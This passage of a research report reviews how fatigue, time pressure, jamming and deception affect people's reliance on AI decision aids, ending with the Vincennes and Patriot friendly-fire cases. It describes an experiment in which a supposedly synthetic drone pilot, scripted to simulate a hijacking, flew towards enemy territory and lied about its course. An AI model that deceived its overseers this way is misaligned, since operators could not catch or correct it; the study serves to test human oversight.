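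Unlike the Berlin students, these operators also did not slow down to check. They finished the task in 73 minutes on the second morning, compared with 103 minutes when rested, and still found about 80% of the main targets. The aid may have contributed little to this performance. It had not improved detection when they were rested, and operators in an earlier study by the same team had also kept up their performance overnight without it. Smith and colleagues could not directly test the aid's value to tired operators because every night session included it.

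Fatigue did make the operators more confident in their false alarms, but not in their correct detections. The Navy uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat, so a tired operator who accepts no more wrong cues than a rested one might still cause more trouble with each of them.

An experiment with human advisers points the other way. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate the distances between European cities, and then showed them an estimate by someone who had supposedly done the task before. Students who had missed a night's sleep moved an average of 43% of the way towards the advice, and rested students moved 34%. The gap was clearest for an adviser who supposedly ranked 52nd out of 100 (34% against 22%). For one who supposedly ranked 7th, it was not statistically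 significant (53% against 47%).

Relying on the better adviser was sensible because it cut the sleepless students' average error to 23%, level with the rested group. The mediocre adviser was off by 55% on average, slightly worse than the sleepless students' own first estimates, so following that adviser more closely gained them little.

These students may have responded differently from the Berlin ones because their adviser was a person, or because they had no way to check the advice. The Berlin students could open another reading if they doubted a diagnosis, but students estimating the distance from Dublin to Helsinki could only guess again. Holbrook's participants also relied heavily on advice about a picture they could no longer see. If the chance to check explains the difference, fatigue should make an officer more careful with an aid that shows its evidence on the screen, and more dependent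 on one that gives only a verdict. No experiment described here has tested that prediction directly.

### Soldiers and teams after longer sleep loss

Soldiers on operations often sleep only a few hours a night for days, which one sleepless night in a laboratory does not reproduce. Most studies of this prolonged short sleep have not included a decision aid, but they show how well tired soldiers could judge a target unaided, and so how well they could catch an aid's mistake.

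*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 15 active-duty soldiers had to tell friend from foe while shooting under a heavy mental load. After one night with only two hours for sleep, they made more errors. After a second, they were also worse at detecting high-value targets. Their accuracy in hitting foes did not change significantly after either night.

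The same review reports that 16 conscripts did worse at handling several tasks at once after about two hours of sleep, but 24 naval aviation trainees improved at a demanding memory task over four nights with four hours of sleep each, perhaps because they had practised it. These studies are too small to show how much sleep loss it takes to impair performance, but two hours of sleep a night seems to do harm that four hours may not.

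Evidence from simulated space operations suggests that extra effort can protect some work for up to three days. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* describes volunteers who went 72 hours without sleep in isolation. They remained fairly steady at complex and manual operations but got worse at simple ones and at telling two things apart. This weakens the hope that tired soldiers will protect what matters most, since deciding between friend and enemy can look like a simple two-way choice. Complex work was not fully protected either. Isolation alone did not affect the volunteers' ability to dock a spacecraft by hand, but isolation combined with sleep loss made them fail more often.

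Military decisions also involve teams, where one person's check is useful only if the others hear about it. *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* (Lutton, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 people worked in teams during 62 hours without sleep. Players scored by dragging objects past hidden barriers. Each player could see some barriers that the others could not, and could stop scoring for several seconds to reveal one to the team. Players revealed barriers noticeably less after 21 hours awake, and the teams' productivity had fallen badly by 36 hours. They also overestimated how well they were working together.

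Revealing a barrier is like telling a colleague that the software has mislabelled a vehicle, because both take time and mainly benefit someone else. If tired people treat such warnings as a lesser task, compensatory control predicts that they will drop them. An officer could then check an aid as carefully as the Berlin students did but not warn the rest of the staff, who would go on trusting it. *The Behavioral Biology of Teams* adds that in the few studies of fatigue and team communication, mostly with military participants, tired teams talked less or stopped talking, and looked for more information in visual form. A shared screen of AI recommendations would be an obvious source of such information.

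### Decision aids under time pressure

Researchers disagree about how settled the effect of time pressure is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust". Its test of the measure assumes this effect, expecting programmers with one hour for a task to score higher than those with four. One of the seven studies it cites is by the team behind *Stuck on Suggestions*, which describes the findings as mixed.

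That team's own experiment shows how both descriptions can be right. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a 10-second limit for half of the images. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's without the time limit and 54% with it.

Despite this, the experts gave up a correct judgment to follow the AI no more often when they were hurried. In 19 of 280 assessments (7%), both with and without the time limit, an expert first placed an image on the right side of a clinically important threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. The experts' average error in those cases was larger under the time limit (28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it), but with only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, that difference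 could easily be chance.

The AI also offset some of the harm of time pressure. Without the AI, the time limit raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With it, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2. A commander who has to decide quickly may therefore be better off with an imperfect aid than without one, even while relying on it more.

Other experiments with AI advice found that people relied on it less wisely when rushed. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), by Haduong and Smith, participants under time pressure relied more on the AI, were worse at telling when to do so, and became less accurate overall. When threatened with losing money, participants took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy and use of the advice still suffered. High stakes and short deadlines usually occur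 together in war, but an experiment on one cannot replace an experiment on the other.

The timing of the advice matters as well. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. In an experiment with 316 participants, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation before answering than when they had to answer first. Participants without time pressure showed no such difference. In a separate experiment with 159 people, those who had worked against a timer behaved in much the same way after the researchers removed it. If soldiers do likewise, habits from a rushed operation could persist into quieter periods when they have time to check the AI's advice.

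Research on luggage screening supports a similar recommendation about when an aid should give its advice, but offers less evidence that people rely more on an aid under time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments in which people searched X-ray images, some with only 4.5 seconds for each. Their paper has the same main title as the 2012 study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. It concludes that an aid can reduce the harm of time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites this work as a case in which time pressure reduced reliance.

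Greater reliance on an aid can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure followed it and did as well or better. In a simulated drone task, time pressure also made people depend more on an aid, which improved results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it was not.

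At least one of these experiments used an explicitly military task. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the deadlines towards the end. Participants then used the automation more often, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. They might have been using it to save time on calculations while still meaning to judge the results themselves, so we can't tell from how often they used it whether they would have accepted a bad plan.

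### Whether fatigue and haste push the same way

Fatigue and haste affected reliance differently in these experiments. Haste usually makes people follow an aid more, especially when they see its advice first. One night without sleep made the Berlin students follow a wrong diagnosis less often and left the Navy operators' reliance about the same. Sleep loss increased reliance only on human advisers whose estimates nobody could check.

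The difference makes sense if fatigue mainly changes how hard people have to work, while haste changes what they have time to do. A tired person can still choose to spend three more seconds on a check, but a hurried person may not have the time. If so, haste should cancel the Berlin effect, and a soldier who is both tired and hurried could be worse off than one who is only hurried. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments combined a sleepless night with a strict time limit on each decision.

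An army would struggle to estimate even the effect of fatigue alone. In the invented example of a force awake for thirty hours, trained users followed wrong advice 8% of the time when rested, and q was their unknown rate after sleep loss. If fatigue reduced that rate in the same proportion as in Berlin, q would be about 1%, and the rate for the whole force would fall from 9.2% to 3%. If the reduction matched the Navy study instead, q would be about 7%, and the force's rate would be 8%. The Navy figure is safer to plan with because it comes from trained military operators doing their own job, although they had up to three hours for each search.

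## Broken links and false data: experiments on degraded communications

The Navy's sonar aid made mistakes at a realistic rate, but nobody was causing them on purpose. Most experiments on human-AI interaction also leave out deliberate interference. The aid stays connected, its information is current, and its errors come from chance or a schedule the researchers set. In war, an enemy can jam the radio link that carries an aid's data or feed its sensors false data.

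Researchers at Arizona State University cut communication links and staged a hijacking while teams of students flew a simulated drone with what they believed was a software pilot. The teams dealt with most of the ordinary faults, but fewer than half stopped the pilot when it headed for enemy territory and gave false reports of where it was going.

### Delay, loss, stale data and deception

Jamming and false data can cause several different problems, and an operator can see some of them more easily than others.

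| Problem | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A drone's video arrives half a second late | A picture that lags behind the controls |
| Loss of the aid | Jamming cuts the link to a targeting program | A blank screen or an error message |
| Stale information | A map shows a tank where it was two minutes ago | A normal map |
| Deception | An enemy sends a drone false navigation signals | A normal map |

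At 40 kilometres an hour, the tank in the third row could be 1.3 kilometres from its marker. A time stamp would warn the operator that the marker is old, but it would not help against deception, because the false position is newly reported.

Operators can also fail to notice that an aid has stopped working. If an enemy jams a sentry's motion sensor, the screen may look the same as on a quiet night, and the sentry may miss an intruder because no alert appeared (an omission error). Operators who do notice the loss must go back to doing the task manually, which the Berlin students found harder when they were tired and had used the more automated aid.

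### Delay in remote control

Civilian researchers have studied delay in detail because companies want to drive vehicles from a distance. Ten people steering a mobile robot with delays of up to 500 milliseconds became markedly slower and less accurate at 200 to 300 milliseconds. In an experiment on remote driving through a city, performance fell once the delay reached about 300 milliseconds. With delays of several seconds, remote drivers go more slowly, brake more often and find the work more demanding. According to *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency*, delay demands extra effort from operators of small drones because they have to predict the aircraft's response before they can see that response.

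A soldier driving a robot would probably have trouble at similar delays, since the limit comes from steering by a delayed image. But these thresholds are little help in judging delayed advice. A commander would not notice a 300-millisecond delay in a recommendation, and whether the recommendation is too old to act on depends on how fast the situation is changing.

The civilian study closest to the problem of stale data is *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), in which some remote operators of a simulated vehicle were not told that the delay had changed. Those who noticed anyway seemed more frustrated, although the participants' driving was still good enough. A driver can notice a delay because the vehicle responds late, but an officer looking at an old marker on a map has no such clue.

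### A simulated drone with a hijacked pilot

The Arizona State experiments, which the US Office of Naval Research funded, tested loss and deception together. The main one, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues), studied 22 teams, each with two students and a "synthetic" pilot. One student planned the route as navigator, the other photographed targets on the ground, and the pilot flew the drone. They communicated only by text. The pilot was really a trained experimenter in another room, who used the limited vocabulary of a software pilot from an earlier study.

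Each team flew ten 40-minute missions, in two sessions a week or two apart. From the second mission on, the researchers injected a display failure and a failure of the pilot into every mission. They added a cyberattack near the end of the final mission.

| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do | Overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The pilot or photographer lost flight information | Pass on the information from another screen | 65% |
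| Pilot | The pilot misunderstood messages, or left a target before the photograph | Repeat the correct information, or send the pilot back | 64% |
| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Notice the change of course and report it | 41% |

The 41% is nine of the 22 teams, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 61%. Deception may not explain the whole gap between this figure and the others. Each team faced the attack only once, late in the busiest mission, when the students had been working for hours and were also dealing with other failures.

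In other ways the test was easy. During training, the researchers had shown the navigator the enemy waypoint and explained what to do if the drone headed for it. The students also had good reason to be suspicious, since the pilot had been making mistakes for nine missions. Their average trust in it fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. Most teams still failed to stop the attack, so lower trust in a machine does not ensure that people will notice when it gives them false information.

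The attackers also did not alter the team's displays, so anyone who compared the pilot's messages with the drone's course could discover the lie. A real enemy might send the drone false satellite-navigation signals, which would make the navigator's map show the wrong position too. The Berlin students who checked their aid's diagnosis had the same advantage, because the tank levels and flow readings they opened were true. If an attacker had forged those readings, more checking would only have made the students more confident in the wrong answer.

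Display and pilot failures look equally difficult on average in the table, but *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reports that teams overcame more display failures and fewer pilot failures as the missions went on. Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, also found that teams recovered better from display failures. They suggest that a failed display is obvious, whereas it takes time to realise that a teammate is behaving oddly. They also suggest that the students trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and let the failure continue.

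### What the better teams did

The better teams changed how they communicated when something went wrong. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* sorted the 22 teams by performance and counted how often they volunteered information. The strongest group did so about 1.2 times a minute in normal flight, 1.6 times during display failures and 2.0 times during pilot failures. The weakest group's rates in the same conditions were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5. The strongest teams also asked more questions when the pilot failed. The groups did not differ significantly in total messages sent.

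A team that has not noticed a problem has no reason to discuss it, so the teams that overcame more failures may have talked more because they had noticed more of them. The result therefore does not establish that talking more helps a team to overcome failures. The researchers also used the number of failures overcome to sort the teams into groups, so overcoming more failures was part of what defined a strong team.

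McNeese and colleagues left two teams out of this sorting because they had scored well on their missions but overcome few failures. An army should be particularly interested in such teams, because they would look excellent in any trial without failures. But the evidence for them is uncertain, because Lematta's (2019) thesis on the same experiment, *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, also excludes two teams but gives different reasons, a measurement error in one case and extremely poor performance in the other.

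Lematta's results show that teams with more varied communication did not always perform better. The strongest teams overcame 1.8 failures per mission and the weakest overcame 1.15. Outside their routine work, the strongest teams sent about 46 messages per mission of a kind they had not sent before, while the weakest sent 36 and the middle group sent 22.

A second experiment offers better evidence of cause because it varied the training. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, divided 30 teams equally among three kinds of training. In one failure, the link from the photographer to the pilot was cut, but the team could get around this by sending messages through the navigator. In another, all six of the participants' workstation screens went dark one after another.

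In one kind of training, the pilot set an example during the practice mission by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. Teams trained this way later overcame more pilot failures than teams with ordinary training. They did no better with display failures, where the researchers had expected the improvement.

Another ten teams were told that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and saw it malfunction in practice. When asked directly whether they trusted the pilot, they reported more trust at the end than the other teams did, but they overcame no more failures than teams with ordinary training. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes may make them more forgiving of the mistakes but no better at correcting them. Johnson and colleagues counted the cyberattack as one of the pilot failures, so their main comparison cannot show whether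 either kind of training helped against deception in particular.

Teams with an untrained human pilot showed the same weakness. In an earlier Arizona State experiment, they overcame about as many failures as teams with a real software pilot. Both did worse than teams whose human pilot was an expert at prompting the others for information.

The participants were all students and other people from around the university, and no enemy threatened their lives. The experiments give reason to expect that soldiers will also find a machine that gives false data harder to deal with than a broken screen. An army should not adopt the 41% figure, because it depends on one attack, a specific warning and displays that remained accurate.

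### Why deception breaks a borrowed accuracy figure

An enemy can also make an aid less accurate without hijacking it, by giving it cases it gets wrong. Suppose an aid correctly identified 95% of vehicles in testing, and an officer working alone correctly identifies 80%. The enemy then finds a disguise that reduces the aid's accuracy to 40%. For simplicity, assume the disguise does not affect the officer's judgment.

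| Disguised vehicles per 1,000 | Aid correct | Officer alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 800 |
| 20 | 939 | 800 |
| 200 | 840 | 800 |
| 500 | 675 | 800 |

If 200 of 1,000 vehicles are disguised, the aid gets 760 of the other 800 right (95%) and 80 of the disguised ones (40%), for a total of 840. If s is the share of vehicles in disguise, the aid's accuracy is 95 - 55s per cent, which falls to the officer's 80% when s is about 0.27.

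In testing, an officer who accepted every answer from the aid did much better than one who worked alone. Once the enemy disguises more than 27% of its vehicles, an officer who still accepts every answer does worse than one who ignores the aid. Reliance that was calibrated in testing has become over-reliance. A study that measured only how often officers followed the aid would find no difference.

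The number of commission errors can rise in the same way. In the earlier invented example, the trained force followed wrong advice 9.2% of the time. If 200 vehicles are disguised, the aid's wrong answers rise from 50 to 160 per 1,000, and the number the force acts on rises from about five to about 15, even if the extra wrong answers are no more convincing than ordinary mistakes.

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula could correct the 95% figure if the army knew how accurate the aid was on each type of vehicle and how common each type would be. But the enemy influences both numbers. If the army retrains the aid to recognise one disguise, the enemy can try another or use the old one less often. A hospital's patients may also differ from those in a published trial, but they do not deliberately adapt to the software.

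Rare deception is especially hard to detect from an aid's average performance. If 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are disguised, overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 93.9%. An army would have to check about 3,300 identifications to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and by then the aid would have misidentified about 40 disguised vehicles, possibly the ones that mattered most to the enemy.

Some civilian results may still be useful because the experiments happen to resemble one way an enemy could deceive people. An enemy who controlled an aid might let it build a good record before using it to mislead. Similarly, Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, and the Berlin students saw 36 correct diagnoses before the false one. These experiments can suggest how people respond to this kind of deception, but their error rates don't measure how often an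 enemy will attempt it.

### Jamming in Ukraine and what operators can check

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drones now carry software that keeps following a target after the pilot has selected it, so they can finish an attack without a link. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect.

These solutions give the pilot very different chances to catch an error. With a working cable, the pilot can watch until the drone hits and may be able to turn it away if a civilian appears. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot see whether the software is still following the right vehicle or change the result, so the last useful check is the one before the link fails. Research on how people respond to advice applies to the choice of target but not to the final approach, when there is nobody to advise.

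The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* argues that teams of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Jamming removes timely control, and false data makes decisions less accurate. Better onboard software may make a drone more likely to hit the right target, but it does not restore the pilot's ability to intervene.

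Even with a working link, people may not use a veto well. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with several simulated drones, greater autonomy reduced stress and workload and improved overall performance. But when the drones acted on their own unless the person vetoed them, participants' decisions and their detection of the drones' mistakes showed signs of complacency. An army that relies on a human veto therefore needs to know how often operators would use it correctly and how often jamming would block it.

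### What space, mining and cybersecurity can lend

Space agencies have long experience with delay. Because the distance to a spacecraft sets the minimum delay, controllers can plan for it by sending a command and waiting for the result. Armies could use this approach for slow tasks over a predictable link, but it would be less useful against intermittent jamming. Mining companies know more about sudden signal loss, since rock blocks radio signals to remote-controlled machines underground. Armies could adapt their procedures for stopping a machine safely, although a vehicle that stops whenever it loses its link would be an easy target in war.

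Neither field offers much evidence about deception, because distance and rock do not deliberately disrupt communications at the worst moment. Cybersecurity research is more relevant. SERC (2018), a systems-engineering research centre working for the US Defense Department, studied how pilots and automation could respond together to cyberattacks on military equipment. It described each possible response by how long it would take and how well the system should perform after recovery, and argued that the pilot and the automation should deal with the uncertainty together. In a related project, SERC argued that people and machines need to work together against unfamiliar attacks, and that operators must learn how far to trust software that detects such attacks. A detector is a decision aid, so an operator can rely on it too much or too little, and an enemy can try to fool it.

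Civilian drone research suggests ways to detect false navigation signals. ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that studies drone safety for the US aviation regulator, recommends a form of watermarking, which adds a known pattern to a system so that forged data will stand out. It also warns that cyberattacks have much stronger effects when several drones operate together. Watermarking could give an operator a reason to doubt a map that looks normal, but a tired soldier might not act on the warning.

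No experiment here answers that question for soldiers or shows how often officers act on a stale map marker that looks current. The cyberattack in the Arizona State experiment followed a script, so it could not show what happens when an opponent studies a team, learns when its members stop checking, and sends false data at that moment.

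## Evidence from combat: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the 2026 war with Iran

Combat involves things the experiments lack, such as an enemy who adapts, real fear and decisions that kill people. But the record is skewed, because investigators study the engagements that went wrong and seldom count those that went right. Two American accidents appear to show opposite errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was diving towards them, although their ship's own data showed it climbing. In 2003 the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries relied on software that had mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

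### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes in the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He drew partly on the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded the radar data and the buttons that operators pressed.

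| Minutes after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew track an unknown aircraft, which they assume to be an enemy |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | Officers tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Rogers holds fire |
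| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent begin soon afterwards |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile launches |

The crew first got the aircraft's identity wrong. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. The airliner sent only the kind of code that civilian aircraft use. But an operator left the IFF receiver set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the receiver may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens the senior officers were watching. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

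When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although the sailor's own console showed a steady climb. The officer in charge of air defence did not check the console directly in front of him before passing the reports to Rogers, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens could not show altitude, and Rogers was using his to follow the gunboats. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. All of the roughly 290 people on the airliner died.

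Fogarty found no negligence. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its information alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. The aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe thought the crew would have treated it as hostile even without the F-14 label.

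### Stress, expectation and memory

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's accounts differed so much from the recordings. With their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The coordinator seems to have reshaped new information to fit a story he already believed, which the specialists called "scenario fulfilment". Someone convinced that an F-14 is attacking expects it to descend. The crew was under great stress, with guns firing, equipment falling, lights flickering and the ship heeling over in a sharp turn at 30 knots.

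This explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and no calm crew faced the same aircraft for comparison. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the range by mistake, or given only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. The range was falling throughout, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent, and calm people make such mistakes too.

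The closest comparison is the USS Sides, which was about 18 miles to the east. Its captain judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims for the Haj. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so its crew had less to fear and better reason to think the aircraft was harmless.

The witnesses misremembered what had happened. Several operators recalled the airliner at between 7,000 and 8,000 feet when the missiles launched. One said of the figure 7,800, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The recordings show that the aircraft was at that height only after a missile had hit it and it was falling towards the sea. Without the recordings, investigators might well have concluded that the airliner had dived at the ship. The survival-school personnel who picked out the wrong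 interrogator were also mistaken despite their certainty.

Later writers have also simplified the case. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point study, cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Department of Defense investigation contradicts this. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to make that judgment. The only identification on its screens was the wrong one the crew had entered.

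The Vincennes crew made two kinds of mistake within four minutes. They neglected accurate altitude data, which shows that people under pressure can make too little use of a good machine. They also took a stray IFF reply as strong evidence of an F-14, which is closer to reading too much into a machine's signal.

### Patriot's false missiles

Patriot can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it is no longer strictly a decision-support system. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argued that the software suited Safeguard's task but not the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot operates. The Army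 had thus carried the engagement software from one setting to another without fully considering the differences, and a force could make the same mistake with a civilian finding.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery tracked it. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

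- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were far broader than the known threat from Iraq required. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about, so it did not answer the battery's encrypted query. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that might have worked.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
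- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training dealt with generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

The inquiry also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence.

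After this accident, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that a person could check again before the system could fire. This precaution contributed to the next accident, which began when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

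An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The inquiries put much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that little of this reached the crews. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army had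 encouraged its crews to trust the system without question. It had also placed inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Hawley diagnosed automation bias, but attributed it more to the organisation than to the operators.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agreed that people should make the final decision, but doubted that putting someone at the console was enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within a minute. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Too much human control can also be dangerous, because a large missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

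After the second shootdown, the Air Force created that opposite risk by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

### What civilian research would have predicted

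The Tornado accident is close to what civilian research predicts. The Patriot crew had very little time, an aid they had learned to trust and almost no independent information to check it against. In experiments, people followed wrong advice more readily under each of these conditions. Studying the screen more closely might not have prevented the accident, because the missing IFF reply supported the software's mistake. The crew needed either a better connection to other units or a reason to wait.

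Hawley had made much the same prediction about Patriot in a 1992 paper. Drawing on research on automation and his own experience of air defence, he warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. He recalls that after the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account of his success, and he did not formally publish the paper until 2005. He also writes that researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, but are very weak at predicting when the errors will come or how many there will be. Civilian findings may therefore hold in war in their direction even if the size of the effect differs.

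The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to compare with the experiments, which measure how often people accept a recommendation. The tactical director gave an order without realising or remembering what the system would do next, so he did not mean to accept a recommendation. A soldier who always resisted wrong advice in a test could still make this mistake.

Someone relying only on research on automation bias would have wrongly expected the Vincennes crew to believe the display. The Berlin experiment, in which sleepless students checked their aid carefully in about 20 seconds, would also have been misleading. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes had about as long and needed only to glance at a console, yet he did not check. Unlike the students, he was in a battle, had radio messages to send, and was hearing the false reports from colleagues he trusted. An easy check may offer little protection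 when people have too much else to do or see no reason for doubt.

The civilian result that best matches what the investigators believed had happened on the Vincennes comes from the Dutch police experiment, in which officers under threat acted more on what they expected to see. However, the experiment involved no decision aid, and the officers made split-second decisions, whereas the Vincennes crew had minutes.

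### What an accident can prove

An accident proves that something can happen and, if the records are good, can also show how. The Tornado inquiry established that a trained military crew fired on a friendly aircraft after their software misclassified it. Military training therefore does not rule out such errors, but the inquiry cannot show how often crews make them.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 depends on what the shootdowns are counted against. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports this as a rate of 18%, which the Army rightly found unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, so the two losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. The Board estimated that, with some 60 batteries in the theatre, Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so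 even a very rare failure could produce a shootdown.

Neither figure measures how often crews followed wrong advice. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many times the software showed a crew a false missile, including the times the crew held fire. The two shootdowns are equally consistent with a rate of 50%, if the software did so four times in the war, and a rate of 0.5%, if it did so 400 times. In the first case, the Army's main problem would be its crews' trust in the software, and in the second, it would be the software itself.

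The Vincennes case has the same problem on a larger scale. More than 1,700 airliners passed through the area's air-traffic control centre in a single week that July, and American warships let almost all of them pass without incident. Investigators had no reason to examine how the ships' crews had reached the right answer, or how close any of them had come to firing.

Near misses can fill part of this gap if somebody records them. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the Vincennes shootdown, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. The pilot of a British Airways flight obeyed the ship's instructions to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's controllers complained. Patriot crews also reported close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but their reports led to no action. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred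 in tests of Patriot software after 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army can learn more about the chance of another accident from these repeated test failures than from the two shootdowns, because testers also know how often the system and crew got it right.

### How the Vincennes led to TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on the crews of ships like the Vincennes. Crist wanted it also to measure the effects of overload on people in simulated battles. By August 1988, the Navy was likely to begin such a study soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. The result was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme on how naval officers judge threats and how displays and training could help them.

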